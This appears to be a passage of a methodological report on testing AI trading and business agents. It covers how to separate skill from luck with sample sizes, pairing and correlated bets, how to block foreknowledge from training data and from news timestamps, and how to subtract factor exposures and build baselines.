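A tester can't speed up the calendar but can run many copies of an agent at once. Whether this helps depends on which kind of luck dominates. If an agent plays P periods with K seeds in each, then

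variance of the average = period variance / P + seed variance / (P × K)

The period variance measures how much the agent's expected profit changes from one stretch of history to another. The seed variance measures how much runs differ within a period. K appears only in the second term, so extra seeds cannot reduce the first term.

Wang's results give a value for the seed part. Two runs of the same model that differed only in the seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. On a bell curve, the average gap between two independent results is 1.13 standard deviations, so the seed standard deviation is about 5.2 / 1.13 = 4.6 points. (Repeating a run with the same seed didn't help. Those pairs ended 5.4 points apart, though the code had changed slightly between some of them.) Suppose that the period standard deviation is 5 points:

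| Design | Total runs | Period part of variance | Seed part of variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period, 100 seeds | 100 | 25.0 | 0.2 | 5.0 points |
| 10 periods, 3 seeds each | 30 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 1.8 points |
| 10 periods, 10 seeds each | 100 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 1.6 points |
| 30 periods, 1 seed each | 30 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.2 points |

Running a hundred seeds in one period doesn't reduce the error that comes from that period's luck. Thirty runs spread over ten periods give a standard error about a third as large, with less than a third as many runs. One seed in each of 30 periods lowers the error further, but the tester then can't separate the luck of the seed from the luck of the period, so two seeds per period is a sensible minimum.

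In practice, returns may vary much more between periods than between runs. *EvolveTrade* (2026) reports the returns of a simple trading agent built on GPT-5-mini, with three runs in each of three separate months of 2025. The monthly averages were 1.89%, −5.06% and 4.15%. Their standard deviation is 4.8 percentage points, roughly ten times the typical standard deviation between runs in the same month, which was never above 0.66 points. Much of the variation between months is presumably the market's own movement, which a tester can subtract, but three months are too few to estimate how much would remain.

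Seeds sometimes matter more than this. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026), which had language models trade Bitcoin day by day, found that one different action early in a run can change all the later decisions and lead to a very different result. A tester should therefore measure both variances in a small pilot before choosing P and K.

Periods also have to be distinct. Two overlapping six-month windows should not be counted as two periods, and twelve consecutive months of a rising market are closer to one period than to twelve. Testers who use only months after a model's training cutoff, so that the model can't have seen the outcomes in training, have few months to choose from.

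A simulator removes this shortage if the tester redraws the simulated world's customers and events as well as the agent's seed. In *Business Arena*, Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models ten times each in a simulated export business that starts with $80,000. They report that reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between models, was 0.626 for a single run and 0.944 for an average of ten. All 150 runs took place in the same simulated world (K = 10 and P = 1 in the formula), and Pan and colleagues point out that they would need to run the models in several worlds to show whether the ranking holds beyond this one.

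### Comparing two agents, or an agent with chance

To compare the averages of two agents, a tester has to allow for luck in both, which doubles the sample:

runs per agent = 2 × (2.8 × standard deviation / gap)² = 15.7 × (standard deviation / gap)²

When two trading models are compared over one period and the seed standard deviation is 4.6 points, detecting a gap of 2 points takes 15.7 × (4.6 / 2)² = 83 runs of each model. The conclusion would apply only to that period. In Wang's 2026 period, the best and worst models were 8.7 points apart on average, and detecting a gap that large takes only about six runs of each.

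Suppose two models each run a simulated business, and their final balances vary from run to run with a standard deviation of $3,000. Detecting an $800 gap between their average balances takes 15.7 × (3,000 / 800)², or about 220 runs of each model. At the prices Andon Labs reported for Vending-Bench 2, that many runs would cost about $23,000 with GPT-6 Sol and $178,000 with GPT-6 Astra. Five runs of each model, the usual number so far, are enough to reliably detect only gaps of about $6,000 or more.

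A standard deviation of $3,000 is a modest assumption. In Business Arena, where the stakes are larger, the published standard deviations for the lower half of the ranking run from about $28,000 to $51,000. GLM 5.2 averaged $55,742 there and Kimi K2.6 averaged $52,533. Confirming a true difference of $3,209 would take about 1,300 runs of each model. The reliability of 0.944 comes largely from the gap between the best and worst models, which averaged $188,488 and $20,856, and is little evidence of how reliably the benchmark orders neighbors in the ranking.

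**A bettor against a coin.** At even odds, each bet's result has a standard deviation of half a win, and the tester compares the agent with a known 50%, so no doubling is necessary. Telling a win rate of 52% from 50% takes (2.8 × 0.5 / 0.02)² = 4,900 independent bets, or about 13 Premier League seasons with one bet on each of a season's 380 matches. Halving the advantage quadruples the number of bets needed, so a win rate of 60% takes 196 bets and one of 55% takes 784. At even odds, the 39 bets that the human placed in KellyBench are enough to reliably detect only a win rate of about 72% or more.

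A comparison with too few runs can miss real differences, and it exaggerates the ones it detects. Suppose one trading model is truly 2 points better than another and each gets five runs. The standard error of the gap is 4.6 × √(2 / 5) = 2.9 points. With so few runs the significance threshold is t = 2.3, so the observed gap has to reach about 6.7 points to count as significant. This happens about one time in ten, and when it does, the published gap is more than three times the true one or, occasionally, favors the wrong model.

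### Giving both agents the same luck

Pairing, which means having both agents trade the same months, is often the easiest way to reduce the sample needed. Subtracting one agent's return from the other's removes whatever raised or lowered both equally. Suppose each agent's monthly return has a standard deviation of 5 points and the two returns have a correlation of 0.8. The difference has a standard deviation of 5 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) = 3.2 points, compared with 7.1 if the agents had traded different months. Pairing therefore cuts the number of months required to a fifth.

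The saving can be much larger when the agents have a lot in common. In *Macro Economists in the Machine*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave language models and a fixed rule the same economic data and used the same program to turn their signals into portfolios of 15 funds, mostly in commodities. Over 124 weeks, the best model-based strategy had a Sharpe ratio only 0.044 higher than the rule's. The standard error of a single ratio over that time is about 0.65, some fifteen times the gap. But the portfolios were so similar that nearly all their luck canceled in the comparison, and the p-value was 0.067. Two equally good strategies would show a gap at least that large only about 7% of the time.

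The p-value comes from a paired block bootstrap. A computer builds a new record of the original length by drawing blocks of consecutive weeks at random from the original, allowing repeats. Drawing whole blocks preserves any connection between one week and the next. The computer uses the same weeks for both strategies to keep them paired, recalculates the gap, and repeats the process 5,000 times.

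In piecework, pairing means giving both agents the same jobs. If one agent passes 50% of jobs and the other 55%, the tester needs about 1,560 jobs per agent to detect the difference when each agent gets separate jobs. If both do the same jobs and their results differ on 15% of them, about 460 jobs are enough. The Remote Labor Index has 240 jobs, enough to detect a difference of about 7 percentage points at that rate of disagreement.

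Pairing removes only the luck that both agents share. If one agent keeps most of its money in cash and the other is fully invested, a rising month favors the second. Only testing over more periods, not running more seeds in the same month, can average out that advantage, so the split between periods and seeds applies to differences between agents too.

### When many bets count as a few

The sample sizes above count independent results, which decisions made on the same day seldom are. If an agent makes m bets at a time and their outcomes have an average correlation of r, then

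effective number of bets = number of bets / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

An agent that opens 20 positions every Monday makes 1,000 bets in 50 weeks. If the results of bets made on the same Monday have a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 bets are equivalent to 1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 149 independent bets. A simple and safe remedy is to average each day's bets and count each day as one result. Wang's tests treat all decisions made on the same day as one cluster for the same reason.

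The same arithmetic applies to copies of one model. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) cites a finding that ten agents built on the same language model have the forecasting power of only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Under the formula, that implies a correlation of 0.68 between their errors. At that correlation, even a million copies would have the forecasting power of fewer than 1.5 independent forecasters.

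A result can also depend on the ones before it. If each return has a correlation of ν with the previous one, Pav's correction divides the t-statistic by √((1 + ν) / (1 − ν)). With ν = 0.2, a t of 2.2 falls to 1.8, and the test needs 1.5 times as much data. Daily profits in a simulated shop may be much more strongly correlated, because a badly chosen price can stay in place for weeks. If ν is 0.9, a year of daily profits provides about as much information as 19 independent days. This supports the advice to count a whole run as one result.

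Serial correlation also distorts the Sharpe ratio. People usually convert a monthly ratio to a yearly one by multiplying it by √12, but Lo showed that this is correct only under special conditions. For one hedge fund, it overstated the yearly ratio by as much as 65%. An agent that owns assets whose prices are updated late will have the same problem, because its losses appear gradually and its returns look smoother than they are.

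### Fat tails and the minimum track record

An agent that sells insurance against rare disasters earns a small, steady income until a disaster happens. Its returns have negative skewness, meaning that large losses are more common than large gains, and high kurtosis, meaning that extreme results are more common than on a bell curve. Both make a Sharpe ratio less certain. Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, took this into account in a formula for the shortest record that can support a claim:

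minimum number of returns = 1 + [1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1) / 4 × SR²] × (1.645 / (SR − SR*))²

SR is the observed Sharpe ratio and SR* is the benchmark ratio, both measured per return period. A normal distribution has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. The number 1.645 is the 95% confidence threshold for a one-sided test of whether the true ratio is above SR*.

The trading agent's yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.95 corresponds to a monthly ratio of 0.274. If its returns are normally distributed, showing that its true ratio is above zero requires 1 + 1.038 × (1.645 / 0.274)², or about 38 months of returns, but the agent has only 12. If the returns have a skewness of −0.72 and a kurtosis of 5.78, it needs about 47 months.

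*The Sharp Razor* (López de Prado, 2017) applies the same skewness and kurtosis to a stronger record. When the measured yearly ratio is 2, showing that the true ratio is above 1 takes 3.24 years if returns follow a bell curve and 4.99 years with that skewness and kurtosis. In another example, a fund has two years of monthly returns, a yearly ratio of 1.59 and severe negative skewness. A tester who assumes a bell curve would be 98% confident that the true ratio is above zero. Correcting for the shape of the returns lowers that confidence to 91%, and it takes a third year of returns to pass 95%.

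The correction can only account for skewness that appears in the record. If an agent risks a rare, large loss that hasn't happened yet, the record won't show that risk and the formula will underestimate the time needed. A tester who knows that an agent sells insurance, or doubles its bets after losses, should add a plausible large loss to the data and check whether the result still holds.

The formula is suited to judging a finished record but not to planning a test, because it takes the observed ratio as given. If the agent's true ratio is 0.95, a 38-month test will produce a lower ratio about half the time and fail. With Pav's figures for a one-sided test, 80% power takes 6.2 / 0.95², or almost seven years. López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd list neglect of power among five common errors in using the ratio in *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*. The formula also doesn't account for how many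 other strategies someone tried before choosing this one, as Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin (2026) note in *Equity Strategy Backtesting*.

### Stopping when the agent is ahead

All these sample sizes are valid only if the tester fixes the length in advance and tests once, at the end. Watching the balance and stopping when the result looks good invalidates them. Someone who had stopped Alpha Arena after two days, when Claude was well in profit, would have reported success for a model that ended the season with a heavy loss.

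Each extra look at the data makes it more likely that an agent without skill will pass by luck. If such an agent is tested once at the 5% level, it has a 5% chance of producing a significant result. If the tester takes five equally spaced looks and stops at the first significant one, the chance is 14%. With twenty looks it is about 25%, and if testing continues indefinitely, some look will eventually be significant. Extending a disappointing test month by month until it succeeds raises the chance of a false positive in the same way.

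A tester can validly look at the results early by raising the threshold. In 1977 the statistician Stuart Pocock worked out the thresholds for a number of looks fixed in advance. With five looks, the t-statistic has to exceed 2.41 instead of 1.96 to keep the overall error rate at 5%, assuming samples large enough for the bell curve to apply. The test can run up to about 23% longer than one with a single look, but a good agent will often pass early.

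A tester can check for skill after every bet in a series by keeping an imaginary balance that starts at $1. To test for a 52% win rate at even odds, the tester multiplies the balance by 0.52 / 0.50 = 1.04 after each win and by 0.48 / 0.50 = 0.96 after each loss. If the agent is only guessing, the expected balance stays at $1, and the chance that the balance ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. If the chance were higher, a gambler could make money on average in a fair game by stopping at $20. The tester can therefore stop at any time and declare skill if the balance has reached $20.

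An agent whose true win rate is 52% reaches $20 after about 3,700 bets on average, fewer than the 4,900 of the fixed test, though about one test in ten takes more than twice that average. The tester must choose the two multipliers in advance. They also determine how small an edge the test can detect, and an agent that wins 51% of its bets may never reach $20.

These methods control how often a tester declares skill where there is none. But the profit when a test stops is likely to overstate the agent's skill, because tests tend to stop at high points. The tester should therefore estimate skill from a further run of fixed length.

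### Sample sizes by task

The table assumes a single comparison, chosen in advance, and independent results except where it mentions pairing. For real businesses, the gap and the assumed variation in profit come from the ten businesses that Astra and Fable ran in Make Me a Million-Bench. If a tester can't collect the sample in the last column, the test can still be worth running for other reasons, such as observing how the agent behaves. The report should then give the smallest difference the test could have detected.

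| Task | Difference to detect | Assumed variation | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live trading | Sharpe ratio of 0.6 against zero | Included in the ratio | 22 years |
| Live trading | Alpha of 3% a year | Residual volatility of 7.2% | 45 years |
| Live trading | Alpha of 14% a year | Residual volatility of 7.2% | 2 years |
| Trading, two models in one period | 2 percentage points | Seed standard deviation of 4.6 points | 83 runs each |
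| Betting at even odds | 52% wins against 50% | Half a win per bet | 4,900 bets |
| Simulated business | $800 | Standard deviation of $3,000 between runs | 220 runs each |
| Real business, by profit | $113 | As in Make Me a Million-Bench | About 25 businesses each |
| Real business, by sales | 3% of clicks against 2% | Follows from the rates | About 3,800 clicks each |
| Piecework, both agents on the same jobs | 55% passed against 50% | Results differ on 15% of jobs | About 460 jobs |

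## Removing foreknowledge and market returns from the score

Collecting more data reduces the effect of luck on the score, but not the effect of foreknowledge or market returns. An agent that knows the future profits from it in every run, and an agent that holds shares profits whenever the market rises. A tester should deal with foreknowledge first, because the regression that subtracts market returns would leave any profit from foreknowledge in the estimate of skill.

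### How an agent comes to know the future

A language model may have read about the test period during training. While building the benchmark rta-bench-1, Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For windows after the model's training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, which is compatible with zero. For 2022, the correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.06 for the small Llama 3.2 3B.

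Models can also memorize exact figures. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3 on 2,000 questions about markets in 2022 and early 2023. The models averaged 85% on questions about a share's price on a given day, where an answer within 1% earned full marks.

Foreknowledge can also come from the tester's own data. Many backtests (tests on past data) match headlines to prices by calendar date, so a simulated agent can read a headline from 16:05 and buy at the 16:00 closing price, which was set before the news came out. Wang tested a simple rule on data from 2026. The rule buys a share for one day after a headline reports better-than-expected results or a raised forecast, and bets against it after worse-than-expected results or a lowered forecast. With headlines matched by date and trades made from close to close, the rule earned 32.0 basis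 points per trade (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent). When each headline appeared only at its publication time and trading started at the next day's opening price, it lost 6.7 basis points per trade. The 178 headlines published after the close account for the difference. They earned 103 basis points per trade under the first method, which added up to more than the rule's entire profit, and lost 8.3 per trade under the second.

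An agent doesn't automatically profit from such a leak. When Wang showed agents the evening's headlines early but still filled their orders at the next opening, their returns did not improve, because the opening price already reflected the news. An agent profits mainly when the simulator also lets it trade at the old price, so a tester has to check the times of both the trades and the news.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, list some less obvious leaks, such as company accounts that were later revised, corrected news stories, and notes that an agent writes after a trade and later rereads. They reviewed 18 studies of trading agents. Timing mattered in 14, none of which fully documented when each kind of information became available. Of the 16 in which a model's memory could matter, 11 reported nothing about it.

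### Testing after the training cutoff

The simplest control is to test only on events after a model's knowledge cutoff, but this leaves a short history that differs for each model. The stated cutoff may also be wrong. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey by Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes an audit in which the knowledge of 2026 models ended three to six months earlier than their makers stated. An error in that direction is harmless in a test that uses only later events, but it blurs a comparison of results before and after the cutoff.

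Li, Zeng and colleagues tested five published trading agents, all built on GPT-4o, on Nasdaq-100 shares in two half-year periods. The model's training data covered the first period, in 2021, but not the second, in 2024. The market rose by about 13% in both periods, but the agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower in the second period than in the first, and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

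The drop fits the memory explanation, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. An annualized Sharpe ratio measured over half a year has a standard error of about 1.4, and the difference between two such ratios has a standard error of about 2, so a fall from 2 to 1 would be half a standard error. All five agents used the same model and were tested on the same two periods, so their results are far from independent. Two markets that rise equally can also differ in other ways, such as which shares rose most.

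More data would not show whether a model scores higher on earlier questions because it memorized the answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, scored five flagship models on forecasting questions that were all decided after the models' cutoffs, so no model could have memorized an answer. Four of the five still did clearly better on the earlier questions than on the later ones. A model's knowledge of the world goes stale after its cutoff, which produces the same pattern as memorized answers, and Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot separate the two.

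Telling leaked answers apart from stale knowledge takes information from outside the test. One option is to look for a sudden jump in errors at a known training cutoff, since knowledge goes stale gradually while memorized answers stop at once. Another is to compare the model with a control model whose training ended before the test period began. Suppose the tested model's score drops by 8 points from the earlier period to the later one, and the control's drops by 5. If the knowledge of both goes stale at the same rate, the remaining 3 points are due to leaked answers. Zhang and Stadie used methods of this kind and found one clear sign of leakage among leading models. In five models whose before-and-after gaps had looked suspicious, they found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested.

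But even a faint memory can matter. If it moves a forecast halfway to the right answer, it halves the error and cuts the squared error to a quarter, which is 75% of the benefit of perfect recall.

*Profit Mirage* also includes an experiment that doesn't depend on the cutoff. Li, Zeng and colleagues altered what the agents saw, for example by deleting earnings reports or replacing real prices with random ones. Between 69% and 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same, so the agents were evidently not relying much on their data. Memory could explain this, but so could a habit of nearly always buying.

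### Hiding names and dates

Masking replaces company names and dates with aliases, so a benchmark can use years that the model has read about. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used masking in KTD-Fin, a benchmark of 300 large Chinese shares in which agents see prices and trading volumes but no news. Their program also converts aliases to real names in the agent's data requests and back again in the answers, so the model never sees a real name. They tested the masking by asking ten models to identify 200 combinations of share and date. The best model had the right company among its five guesses 10% of the time, and no model got both the company and the approximate date right in more than 1.5% of cases.

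Masking changed the reasons that one model, Step-3.5-Flash, gave for its trades. With real names, it bought the distiller Kweichow Moutai as a "liquor leader", although its data didn't include what the company makes. With aliases, it cited only figures such as a 20-day return of 27.4%. Its results hardly changed. Using the same research tools, it lost 2.11% with real names and 1.83% with aliases.

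Wang masked more, because the agents in rta-bench-1 also read headlines. The program rescaled share prices to start at 100, rescaled the dollar amounts in the headlines to match, and hid the names of the best-known people and products. In 43 pairs of runs that differed only in masking, the agents that saw the real names earned 1.3 percentage points more, mostly because they held more shares. Their choice of shares was no better. GPT-5.6 Luna remembered 2022 well, but seeing the names didn't improve its forecasts. A model that passes a memory quiz about the test period may not have used that memory to trade, but the tester can't rule it out and should publish the quiz results next to the profits.

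Masking company names and dates doesn't always remove foreknowledge. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which models worked out the hidden names and dates from small clues, and continued to recall past data even when told not to. A masked test also measures a narrower skill, because an agent that doesn't know share S17 belongs to a drug company can't use its legitimate knowledge of drug companies.

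Some researchers have instead trained a separate model for each year, using only text from before that year. According to Ren and colleagues, a strategy based on such models had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two ordinary models. This suggests that at least 54% (0.95 / 1.76) to 62% (0.95 / 1.53) of the ordinary models' apparent skill is genuine. The true share may be higher, because the specially trained models may also be less capable. The method doesn't help someone who has to test a particular commercial model.

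### Replaying the news and randomizing the future

Leaks through the tester's data are easier to prevent. In rta-bench-1, an agent decides after the market closes and sees only headlines published strictly before the close. A headline with a date but no time is treated as published at the end of the day, so the agent doesn't see it that day. Orders are filled at the next opening price, and trading costs are deducted.

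Wang then tests whether the program works this way. The test records every reply the model gives during a run, then replays those replies in copies of the market where all prices and headlines after a chosen day are random. The agent's inputs up to that day must match the original run byte for byte. Any difference means that information from the future reached the agent. The test needs no new calls to the model, so it costs almost nothing.

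The check's accuracy depended heavily on which days it examined. Wang planted four kinds of leak in 12 recorded runs, 48 leaks in all. The agents traded only every fifth day, and the original check used fixed days that often fell between their trades. It missed 12 leaks, including one that gave the agent the next day's returns. When Wang moved the check to the agents' decision days, it caught all 48 and raised no false alarms.

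A replay check can't detect what a model remembers from training, because the replayed replies already contain it. A tester who uses past data therefore needs a replay check for the data, and also masking or a test period after the training cutoff to control for the model's memory.

### Subtracting factor exposures

With foreknowledge out of the way, the tester can subtract what the agent earned by holding the market or following a known style. The regression in the first section had one factor, the market. Wang's has four:

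agent's return − risk-free rate = alpha + b₁ × (market − risk-free rate) + b₂ × (small companies − market) + b₃ × (growth companies − market) + b₄ × (recent winners − recent losers) + noise

Each bracket is a difference between two returns on the same day, and each b is the agent's exposure to it. A computer finds the exposures and the alpha that leave the least noise in the agent's daily returns, about 250 in a year. The market term removes what anyone would have earned by putting the same share of their money into an index fund. The next two remove the effect of favoring small companies or growth companies (Wang uses the Nasdaq-100 for growth companies). The last term, momentum, removes what the agent earned by buying shares that had already been rising for months.

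Suppose an agent returns 20% in a year in which government bills pay 4%, leaving 16 points to explain:

| Factor | Factor's return, in points | Agent's exposure | Contribution, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 10 | 1.1 | 11.0 |
| Small companies | −4 | −0.25 | 1.0 |
| Growth companies | 8 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Momentum | 6 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Total | | | 15.6 |

Alpha is 16 − 15.6 = 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero given a standard error of about 7 points for one year of trading. An investor could have earned nearly the same 20% by holding a few index funds, without making any decisions about individual companies. Subtracting only the market term would have left 5 points that looked like skill.

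The regression removes only the returns from styles that the tester includes. If the agent had favored chip makers in a good year for chips, and no factor captured this, the gain would appear as alpha. The regression also assumes that exposures stay constant, but agents often change theirs. At the market's peak in February 2020, the agents in rta-bench-1 had 69% of their money in shares on average. They had 14% at the low in March, and only 42% by the end of June, after most of the recovery. A regression with constant exposures includes at least part of the loss from such bad timing in alpha.

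Zhu and colleagues avoid this assumption by using the agent's actual holdings. For each day, they estimate how much of each share's return came from the market and from nine style characteristics, such as momentum and volatility, all measured before that day. They call the rest the share's own return. Multiplying these own returns by the agent's holdings gives the part of the agent's return that came from its choice of shares. The method needs a full record of holdings, which any simulator can provide.

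### Index funds, simple rules and random choices

Wang ran six models from four companies, 91 runs in all. The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.2 3B. Each agent started with $100,000, could hold up to ten of 56 large American companies, and was not allowed to bet on falling prices. The three periods were the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and the rising market from January to November 2026. The table gives total returns, using each model's average over its masked runs:

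| | 2020 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | +25.4% | +1.4% | +8.1% |
| Worst model | +0.9% | −8.4% | −0.6% |
| Index fund (S&P 500) | +17.2% | −18.6% | +12.1% |
| All 56 companies in equal parts | +40.1% | −12.4% | +11.4% |
| Trend-following rule | +67.4% | −5.9% | +19.0% |

Trend following means buying shares whose recent average price has risen above their longer-term average, without forecasting prices. It beat every model in 2020 and 2026. The equal-weight row points to a bias in the list, which consists of companies that are large today and therefore did well in the past.

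In 2022 all six models beat the index fund because they held fewer shares, with 44% of their money invested on average, but the result could easily be mistaken for skill. The best of them, Claude Haiku 5.5, made only four trades that year and had almost no exposure to the market. Xue (2026), in *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*, warns about this kind of result after seeing a model that hardly ever traded. Such a model has few costs and losses, so a leaderboard should show how active each model was.

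The regression confirms that the returns came mostly from exposure. In the median run, the four exposures accounted for 78% of the return when its components were added up in absolute value. No run had a significant alpha, even without correcting for the number of runs tested, and the largest absolute t-statistic was 1.79. A single run is far too short to rule out a useful amount of skill, but the average over all runs is more informative. Average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. These agents may have had a little skill that their mistakes canceled out, but they had no average advantage worth paying for.

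A year of trading gives one return but many decisions, so Wang compared the decisions with random ones. Whenever an agent bought or sold a share, the program replaced it with a random other company from the same sector, traded on the same day and in the same direction. Repeating this 1,000 times for every decision in a run shows what the agent would have earned by choosing blindly within its sectors. An agent without skill should beat half of the random versions. On average, the real runs were at the 54th percentile. Of the 91 runs, seven were above the 95th percentile and six were below the 5th, while chance alone would put four or five at each end. When whole portfolios were compared, the average was the 48th percentile against random companies from the same sectors and the 55th against companies from any sector.

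Comparing the agents' purchases with random companies from the same list removes an advantage that would look like skill in a comparison with an index. Over the 20 trading days after a purchase, the shares that the agents bought beat the index fund by 1.01% on average, with a t-statistic of 2.8. The shares that they sold also beat the fund, by 0.94%, because the whole list did.

Comparing the agent's picks with random choices from the same sector doesn't measure its timing or its choice of sector, because the random choices share both. A tester has to judge those separately, with the regression or with random companies from all sectors.

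Wang also tested whether reading news improved the agents' returns. All five models that traded regularly preferred shares with good news, but when two of them traded without headlines, their returns fell by only 0.3 percentage points (95% interval from −3.4 to +2.7). When the program attached each company's headlines to a different company, returns fell by 2.2 points, and that interval also included zero. Giving an agent the wrong information is an easy way to test any source. If the agent does just as well with it, the correct information was probably not the source of its profit.

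The results of rta-bench-1 apply to a fairly narrow group of agents. Most of the models were small or mid-size, and the three Claude models had only one seed per period. The agents traded weekly, used no tools, and chose among large American companies that thousands of professionals follow. Smaller companies' share prices tend to reflect news more slowly. Wang acknowledges that an agent with its own source of information could also do better.

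### Longer tests, stronger models and a study that finds alpha

In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a system called FINSABER to test whether published results hold up over two decades, and used it to retest two agents, FinMem and FinAgent. The FinMem paper had reported a 62% gain from trading Tesla for six months, while the share lost 20%. In their retest over the same months, FinMem gained 5% with GPT-4o and 20% with the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

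FinAgent and FinMem were tested on data from 2004 to 2024, using shares chosen from the companies that were in the S&P 500 at the time, including ones that later disappeared. When the shares were picked at random, buying and holding them gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.32, against 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. Neither agent had a statistically significant alpha. FinAgent's best was 6.6%, on shares that had recently risen, with a p-value of 0.35. Both agents took too little risk in years when the market rose strongly and too much in years when it fell.

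GPT-4o's training data presumably covered most of these twenty years. Li, Kim and colleagues argue that this could only have helped the agents, which would make the agents' failure more convincing. That is plausible but not certain. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which an older model traded better when the researchers removed company names from the headlines, because general knowledge about the companies had distracted the model. FINSABER also tested only two agent designs, on models that are now old, and each agent traded one share at a time.

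KTD-Fin provides evidence on stronger models. Zhu and colleagues gave ten leading models of early 2026 masked data on Chinese shares from January 2024 to April 2026. Five of the ten beat the index, which rose 37%, and Qwen3.6-Plus returned 85%. Splitting up the returns changes the picture:

| Model | Choice of shares | Market | Style | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | −0.7 | +41.8 | +29.2 | +70.3 |
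| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.2 | +35.0 | +16.6 | +51.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | −14.9 | +40.0 | +11.8 | +36.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −77.8 | +32.1 | +22.0 | −23.7 |

(The figures are percentage points. They are averages over seeds, so the sums differ from the headline returns.)

Only Claude Opus 4.7 gained from its choice of shares, and it gained just 0.2 points in more than two years. If residual volatility was about the same as in Wang's runs, the standard error over this period would be about 11 points, so the top few models can't be told apart. Kimi's loss of 78 points is far larger than that error. The four models that lost most from their choices also traded most, turning over their portfolios 73 to 101 times a year, compared with 14 to 44 times for the other six. Trading costs may therefore explain part of their losses. Zhu and colleagues also trained 18 conventional forecasting programs on the same kind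 of price data. The best returned 87% with much smaller swings than any of the language models, so the data did contain a usable signal.

*Autonomous Market Intelligence* (Chen and Pu, 2026) does report alpha, and its design rules out both kinds of foreknowledge. Since April 2025, Chen and Pu have had a leading language model search the web every night and score each of about 1,000 large American companies from −5 to 5. They simulate buying the 20 highest-ranked shares at the next opening and selling them a day later. In nine months this portfolio gained about 50%, while the index gained 26%. After adjusting for six factors, they found an alpha of 18.4 basis points a day, or about 46% a year, with a t-statistic of 2.46. They estimate that trading costs would take less than a tenth of this alpha.

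This is the best evidence so far that an agent can pick shares, but there are reasons for caution. The standard error is 18.4 / 2.46 = 7.5 basis points, so the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 33 basis points a day, or very roughly 9% to 83% a year. All nine months fall in one strongly rising market. If the 20 shares had something in common that the six factors don't capture, the return from it would count as alpha. Comparing the shares with random companies from the same sectors would help to check this. The alpha also shrinks quickly when the portfolio includes more than the top 20, and the lowest-ranked shares did no worse than the market, although an agent that understood companies should presumably recognize some bad ones. This could be because companies hide bad news better than good news, as Chen and Pu suggest, but luck also tends to produce results that appear in only one portfolio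 out of several.

The positive result doesn't contradict Wang's, because Chen and Pu's model could search freely, covered about 18 times as many companies and made new choices every day. Nobody can rerun those nine months, since the web the model searched has changed. But the project is still collecting data, and we would learn much more from another year of results than from any further analysis of the first nine months.

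### Baselines for a business simulator

A simulated shop has no market index to subtract from its profit, but a tester can build a substitute by running a fixed script through the same simulated world. For a vending machine, the script might reorder from the cheapest supplier whenever stock falls to a week's supply, and charge twice what it paid. The script's profit is what a sensible routine earns in that world, and the agent's profit above that is the closest equivalent to alpha. Suppose the script earns $12,000 in a world with generous customers and $5,000 in a world with stingy ones, while the agent earns $13,000 and $6,000. The agent's scores differ by $7,000, but its advantage over the script is $1,000 in both worlds.

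A shop that sets its prices at random can serve as the null model. In the earlier pricing example, the $1 can earns at most $10 a day, at a price of $2. The script always charges $2 and earns the full $10, while a program that draws a new price between $1 and $4 every day earns $8.48 on average. An agent that earns $9 has reached 90% of the maximum but covered only about a third of the distance between random and perfect pricing, since (9 − 8.48) / (10 − 8.48) = 0.34.

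The tester can also randomize one kind of decision at a time. For example, keeping the agent's orders but shuffling its prices among the days shows whether it gained anything from the timing of its price changes. Replaying the recorded decisions is better than starting new runs, because new runs would mix the effect of the shuffled prices with the usual differences between runs. When Xue ran language models twice in the same simulated markets, with different rules for carrying out trades, the two runs matched in every decision in only 20% of 450 pairs. But a recorded agent can't react to the new prices. If a low price empties the machine early, the next delivery still comes on the old date, so the result holds only for that fixed set of decisions.

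Simulated tests also need controls for foreknowledge, because models are trained on papers about simulators. The tester can rename the products and suppliers and redraw the customers' preferences for every run. If a paper has described the pricing formula, as with Vending-Bench, new numbers may not be enough, and the tester should change the formula itself. Before the test, the tester can ask the model to describe the simulated world without any data, as Wang did with the stock market. The tester can also repeat the replay check by randomizing all customers from a chosen day on. The agent's messages up to that day must stay the same.

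With a real business, the script has to run at the same time as the agent. A tester could set up a standard online shop with fixed products and prices, and give it the same $1,000, week and advertising service as the agent. Its sales would show how much the money brings in without an agent's decisions.

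## Testing many agents at once with the methods of mutual fund studies

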